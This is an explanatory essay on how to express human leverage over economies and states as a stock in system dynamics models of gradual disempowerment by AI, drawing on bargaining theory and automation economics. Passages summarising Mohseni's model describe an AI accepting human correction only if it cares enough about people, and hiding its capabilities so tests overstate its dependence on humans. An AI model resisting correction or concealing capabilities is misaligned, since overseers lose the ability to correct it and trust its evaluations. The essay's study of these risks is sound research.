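# How to define human leverage over economies and states as a stock in a model

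## Why people's hold over institutions might weaken, and what a stock is

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over societal systems as AI replaces people step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and a revised version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier writing on AI risk mostly imagined an abrupt event, such as an AI system seizing control or a person misusing one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence without such an event, while every company and government acts on ordinary incentives.

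Some researchers would like to simulate that process. A common method for slow social change is system dynamics, which represents a system as quantities that build up, run down and affect one another over time. To use it, they would first have to express human leverage as a number. Human leverage is the extent to which people can change what an economy or state does, because it needs something they can give or withhold or because its rules give them a say.

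### Why economies and states serve people at all

AI researchers usually call a single AI system "aligned" when it does what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply "alignment" to economies, cultures and states, meaning the degree to which these satisfy what people want. They trace it to two mechanisms. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. Implicit alignment comes from the fact that economies and states run on human labor and cognition. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools even if nobody votes for them, and an army of citizens contains people who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit mechanism may contribute more to alignment than the explicit one, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or state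 without it.

The paper's example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Customers can buy one because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all do their jobs, mostly out of self-interest. Customers have money to spend mainly because they can also do useful work. This cycle of work and spending is a large part of the United States economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year), and the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to people for work, has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

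States depend on people for taxes, administration and military service. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit told CBS News that states that stop needing their citizens are less likely to be democratic. He compared them to today's oil states, which can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing most of their people.

On this account, AI weakens both mechanisms because firms and governments that keep people involved lose to rivals that don't. Once AI can do the work, the implicit mechanism fails first, and much of the explicit one fails as a result. Strikes do little harm to an employer that can use AI to fill in, and boycotts do little harm to a company that makes few of its sales to households. Elections can continue while politicians take advice from AI systems on which laws to pass and how to word them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits loses less by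 ignoring its voters. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of human influence in one system tend to spread to the others.

Nearly all of this is reasoning about incentives. The two ratios show that the American economy still runs largely on people, but not how much say people get in return. A definition of leverage has to connect the economy's reliance on people to the say they get.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

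Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their part in economic and political decisions shrinks. They may enjoy less crime and better public services, but their votes decide little. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because producers no longer find it worthwhile to maintain the supply chains people depend on. They also face a state that treats human input as a security risk.

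A model can show people gaining or losing leverage depending on whether it tracks the amount of output they command or their share of it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and people command 60 of them. Decades later it produces 1,000 and people command 120. Their purchasing power has doubled, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 12.

Both degrees concern populations and institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) study something smaller, which they call situational disempowerment, where a person relies on an AI assistant and ends up with a distorted picture of reality or acts against their own values. That paper, which shares two co-authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, treats the structural loss as separate and more permanent.

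### What Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure

Their section on estimating disempowerment contains a list of indicators, sorted by system:

- For the economy: the labor share of GDP; an AI share of GDP, counted apart from both labor and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centered industries.
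- For culture: the proportion of widely consumed content that people rather than AI systems create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are; changes in how culture passes from one person to another; tests of how well AI models can move people emotionally, persuade them or invent ideologies.
- For politics: the complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

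They would also watch for early signs of feedback between systems, such as AI taking part in lobbying. They do not define a single quantity that combines these indicators, and they concede that nobody has an outside reference point for measuring alignment in many of the systems. A simulated curve in the paper tracks wages, not influence, through full automation. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

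### Stocks, flows and loops

A bathtub is enough to explain the vocabulary. The tub contains 100 liters of water, the tap adds 8 liters a minute and the drain removes 5. The water is a stock, a quantity that accumulates and that someone can count at an instant. Tap and drain are flows, rates that fill or drain a stock, measured per unit of time. The units keep them apart: liters for the stock, liters per minute for the flows. After one minute the tub contains 100 + 8 − 5 = 103 liters, and a simulation program repeats the same sum for every stock at every step:

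stock after the step = stock before it + (inflow − outflow) × length of the step

*Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2008) describes a stock as the memory of all the flows that came before. If someone shuts the tap and plugs the drain, the water stays at 103 liters. A stock changes gradually because it can change only through its flows, here the tap and the drain. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (Adler, 2026) gives inventories, bank balances and populations as everyday examples.

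An auxiliary variable is a quantity calculated at each moment from stocks and flows, and its own past values don't affect it. If the tub has room for 200 liters, the fraction filled is an auxiliary. No flow changes that fraction directly. It changes when the amount of water changes, and it changes at once if someone installs a larger tub.

A feedback loop arises when a stock affects its own flows. In a bathtub, deeper water presses harder on the drain, so water leaves faster. Suppose the tap adds 8 liters a minute and the drain removes 5 percent of the water each minute, which is 5 liters when the tub holds 100. The level rises until the tub holds 160 liters, when the drain removes water as fast as the tap adds it. This is a balancing loop, in which the effects of a change counteract it. In a reinforcing loop, the effects enlarge the change. Savings of 1,000 dollars at 5 percent interest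 earn 50 dollars in the first year and 52.50 in the second, because the interest earns interest.

Reinforcing loops can also run downward. Kulveit and colleagues describe one they call anticipatory disinvestment, which a modeler could use almost unchanged. Firms and students expect AI to take over a task, so they invest less in learning it. Fewer people can then do the task well, which makes AI more likely to take it over, as they expected.

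The argument has far fewer balancing loops, which counteract change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback only where it makes the risk worse and leave out whatever might slow the process, above all organized opposition and open conflict. This is somewhat too strong, because they do consider one system restraining another. For example, they discuss a state that redistributes AI profits, but argue that this merely makes people dependent on the state instead. Jedlička's objection still matters a good deal in a simulation, because a model with only reinforcing loops will accelerate in whichever direction it first moves. A modeler who leaves out resistance therefore determines the outcome in advance.

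### The freeze test

A candidate for leverage is a stock if it could still be counted when every flow is stopped at an instant. This test follows from the definition of a stock as a quantity measurable at a specific moment. Modelers of quite different systems also use this definition. For example, *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) applies it to research and development projects.

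The labor share is not a stock, because it is a year's pay divided by a year's national income, and both are flows. In a frozen economy, nobody would be paying wages or earning anything, so there would be nothing to divide. A statistician could still look up last year's figure, but that is a record of past flows. The number of trained workers is a stock, measured in people, because a census taker could still count every nurse and electrician in a frozen economy. Training and immigration add to the number, while retirement, death and forgotten skills subtract from it.

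Treating the labor share as a stock makes a model misrepresent how it behaves. The modeler has to invent an inflow and an outflow for it, and the share can then change only gradually. The actual labor share can change sharply within months if wages or profits do. The number of trained electricians changes more slowly because training one takes years.

Some quantities that are not stocks also pass the test. For example, union density, the fraction of employees who belong to a union, can be measured in a frozen economy by counting the members and the employees and dividing. But a modeler who asks what flows into union density will find that it has no inflow of its own, because people who join a union flow into the stock of members. Density is an auxiliary calculated from that stock and the stock of employees. So a candidate must be measurable in a frozen economy and also have its own inflow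 and outflow.

Most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose fail one criterion or the other. Shares of GDP, shares of decisions and unsupervised spending are all flows or ratios of flows. Wealth is a stock, and so is the body of law in force, which legislatures add to and repeal from. One can measure its length in pages, though page count is a crude guide to whether anyone understands it. Being a stock doesn't make something leverage, since a country could have millions of trained workers whom no employer needs.

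### Variables without units, and the models that exist

System dynamics modelers include soft variables, quantities such as trust that have no agreed unit or way to measure them, because leaving one out amounts to claiming that it has no effect. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) list several models of trust. But if a modeler never defines a soft variable, nobody can check its starting level, rate of decline or danger threshold against observations, and the modeler can get any result by choosing those three values.

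Searches of arXiv, of the wider web and of the titles in those proceedings turned up no stock-and-flow model of human leverage over economies and states. They did not extend to forum posts, where one may well exist. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, comes closest. Sahoo's central variable is human decision-making capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend. It behaves as a stock:

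capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × delegated share − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

The delegated share, the fraction of decisions made without human deliberation, is an auxiliary variable that rises as capacity falls, which closes a reinforcing loop. The equation has no inflow. Its bracket never exceeds 1, so capacity can fall or stay constant but never grow. Sahoo presents irreversible decline as a finding, but an equation without an inflow could hardly produce anything else. The recovery that Sahoo reports under a full package of reforms must therefore come from outside the equation.

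Capacity also has no unit. Sahoo takes the two rates from research on how organizations and individuals lose skills, so the speed of decline has some empirical basis, but the level of capacity has none. With full delegation and constant disuse, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year, falling to half its starting value in under four years and to a tenth in a little over twelve. The paper's baseline estimate is 18 years to the point of no return, give or take three. Any such date depends on where the modeler sets the threshold, on a scale that nobody knows how to interpret.

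The other related models concern different quantities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual disempowerment, but the flowchart has no stocks. Two system dynamics models deal with jobs and incomes. *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* uses Australian data on underused labor and demand, and Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* simulates employment and income distribution in the United States. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) and *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) give equations for how AI affects human thinking.

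Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, also model skill, and they handle the unit better than Sahoo does. Their human capability runs from 0 to 1. It grows through practice on the tasks people still do themselves and decays on the tasks they delegate, so it has both an inflow and an outflow. They tie the scale to PISA, the international test of school pupils, by setting 1 equal to 787 points. The average score of 500 in 2003 becomes a capability of about 0.64, and the model can be tested against later results. But it covers only what people can do, and a country's pupils could score far above 500 and still grow up with no say over its government.

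## Deciding whose leverage over whom is modeled, and testing the definition

Leverage requires two parties and a decision they might disagree about. Nurses, for example, may have a lot of leverage over their hospital about shifts but none over their government about war. So a modeler has to decide whose leverage to track, over whom, and over which outcomes before choosing a quantity.

### Whose leverage

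The model could track the leverage of everyone alive, the citizens of one country, its workers, or the median person, who has more leverage than half the population and less than the other half. The choice can change the result, because citizens include retired people, who can vote but have no work to withhold, and workers include foreigners, who may not be able to vote.

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason against modeling leverage as a total for all people, even though gradual disempowerment is a claim about humanity. It argues that the convincing versions of the story come down to either misaligned AI, meaning AI systems with aims nobody intended, or power concentrated among a few humans. When wages disappear, the post argues, income goes to the owners of capital, who are still people. If AI systems earn wages of their own, competition may push these down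 to the cost of the computing they run on, and otherwise the state can tax them. The few dozen people who lead the main states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers what is coming and agree to stop it. The author accepts that most citizens could lose out, but guesses that with alignment solved, a loss of power by all humans is ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

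Kulveit replied under the post that people at the top often control less than their titles suggest. AI systems in a government might serve the institution and leave its nominal leaders to approve what it does. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has very little say in it. Ownership is also less secure than it looks, because owners depend on the state to enforce their claims. Another defender of the paper added that someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses their pension might.

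A commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and an execution, which resembles a takeover more than a gradual loss. That seems right about the seventeenth century, but the objection also relies on the assumption that whoever holds an office holds the power, which this history doesn't justify. The factor of ten is a guess from a set of rough notes. The post's author tried to build the best case for all humans losing power even with alignment solved, and found it more convincing than expected, but still didn't rate it as a major threat.

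A modeler doesn't have to settle this dispute, but the model must be able to represent both outcomes. Suppose leverage means the value of output a person could hold back in a year. In a town of 1,000 workers, each can hold back 50,000 dollars, so the total is 50 million. After automation, ten owners of AI systems can each hold back 8 million dollars, and each of the other 990 people can hold back 1,000 dollars. The total has risen to about 81 million, while the median has fallen by 98 percent. Separate figures for the owners and for everyone else would show whether one group lost leverage or both did.

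### Over whom, and over what

The other party could be a firm, a government or a population of AI systems. The choice matters because each needs different things from people. A delivery company that automates its warehouses no longer needs warehouse workers, but the government may still need their taxes.

Treating AI systems as the other party makes sense only if they behave as though they pursue their own goals. Mohseni (2026) treats them this way in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, without claiming anything about what goes on inside them. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and the question is how much those people care about everyone else.

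The choice of which outcome to measure can reverse a model's conclusion. Satisfying people who care only about consumption may take few resources, so an AI system with limited goals has little reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this argument but shows that it fails for people who also want to be able to correct the AI system. Correction interferes with the system's goal, so the system accepts it only if it cares enough about those people, and it has to care more the better the correction works. A model that measures leverage over living standards could therefore show people doing well while they lose all control over decisions.

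### Power as dependence

Political scientists, economists and sociologists proposed several ways to measure power in the 1950s and 1960s. In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this as the probability that B acts when A intervenes minus the probability that B acts when A doesn't. If a government raises the minimum wage with probability 0.7 when unions threaten to strike and 0.3 when they don't, the unions' power over that decision is 0.4. The subtraction excludes actions B would have taken anyway. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have kept right without the command, so his power over them is zero.

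The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that this measure leaves out opportunity costs, meaning the value of what someone gives up by choosing one course over another. Suppose two unions each raise the probability of compliance by 0.4, one by writing a letter and the other by striking for three months. Dahl's number is the same for both, although the second union gave up far more. Harsanyi therefore added what A gives up by trying to influence B and what B would give up by refusing. He called the second of these the strength of A's power.

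The sociologist Richard Emerson's article *Power-Dependence Relations*, also from 1962, is the most useful of the three for this purpose. Emerson set A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B cares more about what A provides, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. Automation reduces employers' dependence on workers mostly by giving them an alternative. A warehouse company wants parcels moved as much as before, but machines can now move them.

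Emerson also described four ways an unequal relation can become more equal. The weaker side can care less about what the stronger side offers, or find it elsewhere. The stronger side can come to value the weaker side more, or lose its alternatives because the people who could supply it join together. The gradual disempowerment argument has too few balancing loops, and a modeler can turn each of these four changes into one.

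### A bargaining example

The mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining expresses dependence in numbers. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

Suppose that people and the owners of automated firms can together produce 100 units a year. If they stop cooperating, people can produce 10 on their own and the owners 40. If people receive x, their gain is x − 10 and the owners' gain is (100 − x) − 40, so the solution maximizes

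(x − 10) × (60 − x)

The product is largest at x = 35, which gives each side its fallback plus half of the remaining 50. Suppose automation raises the owners' fallback to 80. Only 10 units then remain to split, so people get 10 + 5 = 15. Their skills, their own fallback and total output have not changed.

Even in this small example, leverage could mean several things:

| Quantity | Before | After | Fall |
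|---|---|---|---|
| What people receive | 35 | 15 | 57% |
| What people gain over their fallback | 25 | 5 | 80% |
| What the owners' side can't produce without people | 60 | 20 | 67% |

The amount people receive is a poor measure of their leverage, because in the first case they would have 10 of their 35 units even if they had no influence on anyone. Their gain over that fallback depends partly on how well each side bargains. Nash's solution treats the two sides as equally strong bargainers, but later versions give them different weights. If people could secure only a fifth of the remaining 50 units, they would receive 20 instead of 35, even though the owners would depend on them just as much. The output that the owners can't produce alone is the measure closest to Emerson's dependence.

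The same arithmetic produces relative disempowerment when output grows. If automation raises joint output to 1,000 and the owners' fallback to 800, people receive 10 + 95 = 105, which is three times what they had at first but only about a tenth of the total.

### What the mutualism paper proves and assumes

Mohseni uses bargaining theory to examine the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. The benchmark is how well off people were before AI. Bargaining guarantees people only their fallback, which is what they would have without a deal. That can be below the benchmark, for example if AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

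In the model, humans and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human support, from 0 to 1. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, an agreement can leave both sides better off than without each other only when

independence < 1 − the share of resources humans need

The share humans need is the larger of the share that makes them as well off as before AI and the share that keeps human workers and institutions functioning. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so a quarter of them restores the old standard of living. Suppose also that workers and institutions can function on less than a quarter. Exchange can then work until the AI can produce 75 percent as much without people as with them. The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because greater capability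 raises its output with and without human help in the same proportion.

Humans may also be able to impose costs on the AI if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures these as a fraction of the AI's output and adds them to its dependence, which is 1 minus independence:

leverage = dependence + costs humans can impose

An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them above their old standard only if this sum exceeds the share of resources they need for it. With independence at 0.9 and costs of 0.05, leverage is 0.15, which is too little if people need a quarter of the resources. Sufficient leverage makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get either their fallback or just enough to keep them working, whichever is better for them.

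Another of Mohseni's results affects which population to model. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, they undercut one another until each receives only its fallback, however much the AI depends on the input. A group has leverage only if it controls, alone or in a coalition, something the AI can't get from anyone else. In a computed example, a small elite that controls computing and its supply chain stays above its old standard until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else needs a highly aligned AI much earlier to stay above theirs. The population average can rise while most people fall below where they started.

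These results follow from the model's assumptions, which include the decline in leverage. Mohseni assumes that as the AI's capability grows, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, the losses people can impose on it shrink relative to its output, and people lose more if bargaining fails. Mohseni argues that these trends are plausible but acknowledges that the model doesn't produce them. If the economy keeps creating new tasks that need people, the AI's dependence on them may never end. A simulation of gradual disempowerment would have to generate the decline in leverage from its own stocks and flows.

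### Five tests for a definition

A definition of human leverage should pass five tests:

1. It passes the freeze test, or the modeler openly treats it as an auxiliary variable.
2. It has a unit. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 means nothing until someone can say what it is a fraction of.
3. A modeler can measure it without looking at the outcome it should explain. Anyone who works out leverage from how often governments give in can't then use it to explain why they give in.
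4. It behaves sensibly with no automation and with full automation. A measure of how much employers need human work, for example, should reach zero when they need none.
5. It doesn't count one source twice. Someone who earns 100 dollars, pays 20 in tax and spends 80 has one source of income. Adding wages, taxes and spending gives 200.

Dahl's measure fails the requirement of independent measurement if a modeler uses it to explain the same decisions it was calculated from, but it is still a good way to check a model's predictions afterward. Emerson's dependence meets the requirement better because a modeler can estimate it from the price and supply of substitutes before any dispute begins.

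Mohseni's leverage is an auxiliary with a clear unit, a fraction of the AI's output. When the AI is fully independent, leverage falls to whatever costs humans can still impose, which is sensible. Leverage is hard to measure because someone has to estimate what AI systems would produce without people. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI, it may have reason to hide what it can do. Tests would then overstate its dependence. A modeler also risks double counting. When technicians walk out of a data center, the lost output could count as dependence or as an imposed cost, and the modeler must choose one.

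### Models that use human capability

Several recent models use human capability as their human variable. The one by Park and colleagues puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability, D is the fraction of tasks people delegate to AI, and K is the capability of AI. The left side of each equation is a rate of change. In the first equation, people learn at rate α on the tasks they still do and forget at rate β on the tasks they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people relearn slowly even when their capability is zero. In the second equation, delegation grows at rate γ when AI is more capable than people, and at rate δ through social pressure from the average level of delegation, D̄.

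Fitting the first equation to international school test scores from 15 countries gave α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. With these values, at the 2003 average capability of 0.64, learning and forgetting balance when people delegate about 54 percent of tasks. At 90 percent delegation, capability falls by about 0.002 a year, or 1.6 test points, if the rates are annual.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people at different levels of AI capability (K). Average human capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. They call this threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, since existing evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting but not a sudden collapse.

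H does fairly well as a measure of skill. It passes the freeze test, and examiners can measure it without knowing anything about how governments behave. Its unit is less well defined, because elsewhere in the paper H stands for how often doctors find precancerous growths, for spatial memory, and for pilots' awareness of their situation. Park and colleagues give each of these uses its own rate of forgetting, fitted to a single observation. For the pilots, they treat a 38 percent failure rate as a 38 percent loss of capability, though a pilot who narrowly fails a test has lost far less than all of their capability. Delegation has a similar problem, because the school data include internet adoption but not how many tasks pupils gave to AI.

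Scale is a bigger problem in two other models. In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, human cognition can be any number from zero upward and has no unit. The fraction of thinking that people hand to AI is in the denominator of its equilibrium value, so that value grows without limit as the fraction approaches zero, and a population that never used AI would become infinitely capable. The paper presents the model as a conceptual framework without quantitative validation, so these properties may not matter for its purposes, but they rule the variable out as a measure of leverage. Jolakoski and colleagues express reasoning and knowledge on the IQ scale, where 100 is the population average and zero doesn't mean an absence of intelligence. Test publishers periodically reset that average, so a modeler would have to keep the old norm to detect a decline that affects everyone.

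None of these capability variables works as a definition of leverage, even if measured accurately. Suppose that every employer and government delegates all its tasks to AI tomorrow, so that D = 1. In the equations from Park and colleagues, capability (H) is still 0.64 the next day. At the rate of forgetting from the school data, again read as annual, capability takes about 170 years to halve. A modeler who used H as leverage would conclude that people keep most of their leverage over the economy for generations after it stops needing their work.

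Human capability can still affect leverage through people's fallback, because skilled people can produce more on their own if cooperation ends. In the bargaining example, suppose the owners' fallback is already 80 and lost skills cut people's fallback from 10 to 5. People then receive 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 instead of 15. This loss of 2.5 units is much smaller than the 20 they had already lost when the owners stopped needing their work.

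## Labor that cannot be replaced

In the bargaining example, the owners could at first produce 40 of the 100 units on their own, so they depended on people for the other 60. Work that employers can't get done without people is the first candidate for measuring human leverage, and it is the closest of the five to Emerson's idea of power as dependence.

The labor share is the closest published statistic to the leverage people have through their work. It roughly measures what an economy would lose if a few people stopped working, but it is a poor guide to what happens when many stop, because an economy could pay workers a tenth of its income and still produce nothing without them. To model that case, the modeler needs the withdrawal loss, the fraction of output lost if a stated number of people stop working for a stated time.

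### What the labor share measures

American workers received 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the data are preliminary. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share fell 1.6 percent over the year, or a little under one percentage point. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent of national income that Kulveit and colleagues cite, because it covers only part of the economy and divides pay by output rather than by national income.

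The labor share approximates the loss from a small withdrawal of labor because employers in a competitive market hire until the last worker adds only as much output as they cost. If that worker leaves, output falls by about their pay. If 1 percent of all workers leave, output falls by about 1 percent of total pay, which is 0.53 percent of output when the labor share is 53 percent. Where employers can pay workers less than the value of what they add to output, the labor share understates even this small loss.

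The cause of the falling labor share is also unclear. *Input specificity and labor's bargaining power* (Samartzidis, Mundt and Schulz, 2024) reviews several explanations for the longer American decline, including cheaper machines, automation, and the growth of very profitable firms that spend little of their income on wages. It also cites research in which workers' declining power accounts statistically for nearly all of the decline. If that research is right, the falling labor share is partly a result of lost leverage, so a modeler can't also use it to explain that loss.

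### When a few people stop and when everyone does

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of machines and labor. Economists often use this one:

Y = [(1 − a)K^r + aL^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is machines and other capital, L is labor, and a is the weight of labor. The exponent r determines how easily machines can replace people. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2 percent more machines per worker. At an elasticity of 1, r is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = K^(1−a) × L^a.

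Suppose K and L both equal 1 and a is 0.6. Output is then 1, and the labor share is 60 percent if employers pay workers what they add. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.4 + 0.6√L)². If 10 percent of people stop working, L falls to 0.9 and output to 0.94, a loss of 6 percent. If everyone stops, output falls to 0.16, a loss of 84 percent.

The table gives the loss of output for other elasticities, and for an economy where a is only 0.1:

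| Elasticity | a = 0.6: 10% stop | Half stop | All stop | a = 0.1: 10% stop | Half stop | All stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 38% | 100% | 1% | 9% | 100% |
| 1 | 6% | 34% | 100% | 1% | 7% | 100% |
| 2 | 6% | 32% | 84% | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| 5 | 6% | 31% | 68% | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Perfect substitutes | 6% | 30% | 60% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

When 10 percent of people stop working, output falls by about a tenth of the labor share in every row, unless the elasticity is close to zero. In that case every machine needs its own operator, so a tenth of the machines stand idle and output falls by 10 percent. At other elasticities, the loss from a small withdrawal is almost no help in predicting the loss from a complete one.

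The economy with a = 0.1 could be one where machines have taken over most tasks. If everyone there stops working, output falls to zero when the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is 1 or less, but only by a tenth when machines are perfect substitutes. Labor receives a tenth of all income in both cases.

The loss is very sensitive to the elasticity in this range. With a = 0.1, a complete withdrawal causes a loss of 100 percent at an elasticity of 1 and 27 percent at an elasticity of 1.5. Economists estimate elasticities from modest changes in wages and machinery, so any figure for a complete withdrawal is an extrapolation. A modeler should therefore run the simulation with several elasticities.

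### When computers can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to labor once AI can do every kind of work. The model has two premises: computers can eventually perform any task if they have enough compute (computing capacity, measured in operations per second), and the supply of compute grows without limit. The economy can use people, compute or both for a given task:

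work done = human work + compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one unit of human work

If replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 5 units of compute, then 10 hours of human work plus 50 units of compute amount to 20 hours of bookkeeping. Some tasks, such as therapy, may depend on a human touch. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of it, but that replacing an hour of this work takes a lot of compute.

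Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. If output is to grow without limit, bottleneck work must either grow without limit too or become ever more valuable. Restrepo suggests it may include energy production, logistics and national security. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows, without its price rising much. Examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

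The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy while computers did everything else. As compute grew, the other work would expand and energy would not, so extra energy would become more and more valuable until it was worth using compute to produce it. People may still do some bottleneck work alongside the machines. Supplementary work can remain entirely human if automating it is never worth the compute.

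If all work is bottleneck work, output then becomes

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Before full automation, people and computers make each other more productive. Afterward, their contributions simply add up. Supplementary work that people still do adds another term to the formula, but this term is always smaller than the value of the compute it would take to replace those people.

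Suppose A is 1, the economy has 900 units of compute, and replacing all workers would take another 100. Output is 1,000. Workers earn the value of the compute they save, which is 100 in total, so the labor share is 10 percent. If compute grows to 9,900, output rises to 10,000 and workers still earn 100. Their share is now 1 percent, and it approaches zero as compute continues to grow.

In this case, labor and compute are perfect substitutes, so the withdrawal loss equals the labor share even if everyone stops working. With 900 units of compute, the economy loses 10 percent of its output. Confusing the two measures would be harmless in such an economy, but it matters a great deal during the transition to it, when some essential tasks still need people.

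Labor's share could take a long time to become tiny. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second (based on 2023 data) and a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a person takes 10^16 operations a second, the lower estimate for a brain, replacing 8 billion people takes 8 × 10^25. Compute would have to grow about eight-million-fold before the labor share fell to 1 percent. If AI needs far less compute than a brain to do the same work, the share will fall much sooner.

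Restrepo's bottlenecks also differ from the work a strike could use to stop the economy, because his definition concerns long-run growth. In the production function with a = 0.6 and an elasticity of 2, labor is a bottleneck because its value keeps rising as machines accumulate. But a complete withdrawal of labor, which would initially reduce output by 84 percent, would reduce it by only 24 percent once there were 100 times as many machines. Conversely, a sudden walkout by judges could cause chaos even if their work is supplementary to growth.

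Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning the knowledge of how to do all work with compute). The argument is that a small group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so an efficient economy keeps them outside the zone only if they add at least as much there. Restrepo notes that this fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for other scarce resources, such as land. If the argument holds, the result is relative disempowerment, in which people earn no less than before but the economy would produce almost as much without them.

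### Objections to Restrepo's model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question whether compute can replace all human work. For example, people watch athletes partly because they are human, so a faster machine wouldn't provide the same thing. Thompson et al. conclude that this does little to weaken the growth results, because AI only needs to automate enough tasks for output to keep growing. It matters more for leverage, since performers whom audiences refuse to replace could still withhold their work, although an economy could produce food, power and weapons without any professional sport.

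Their objection to the production function is more serious. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling compute and labor doubles output. Scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals could prevent this. The function must also describe what consumers want, which changes as they get richer. Demand for some goods reaches a limit, and people value some other goods because few can have them. People may also want meaningful work for its own sake, which full automation would take away. These possibilities could slow growth or leave more work for people, although a mineral shortage alone wouldn't create a need for human labor.

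Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers will gain. Restrepo compares an economy without AGI to a fully automated one, but actual workers will start from today's partly automated economy. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI companies could also gain enough political power to change how the economy distributes income, so that employers no longer pay workers the value of their work. This last objection is the most important for a model of leverage, because Restrepo's wage calculations assume that markets will keep paying people the value of their work, and a model of leverage should determine whether people can secure that payment.

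Finally, Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues point out that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 percent a year around 2000 but by only 4 percent a year in 2015–2018, though the chips that run AI kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computer vision for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Twenty years of halving would cut costs about a million-fold, so the estimate can only hold for tasks that are extraordinarily expensive to automate today.

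How fast compute grows also affects how wages should move in a simulation. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, wages adjust smoothly as firms automate one task after another. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages can jump. In this second case, automating the last task that a group of workers can do always cuts their wages at once, because they have no other task to move to.

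### Workers who can stop other people's work

The production function treats all workers alike, but some groups can stop far more output than others. Suppose a power company sells $4 million of electricity a day to a steelworks and a car factory. The steelworks supplies the factory, which sells $100 million of cars a day. If nobody else can supply the electricity, the power workers can stop all $100 million of sales.

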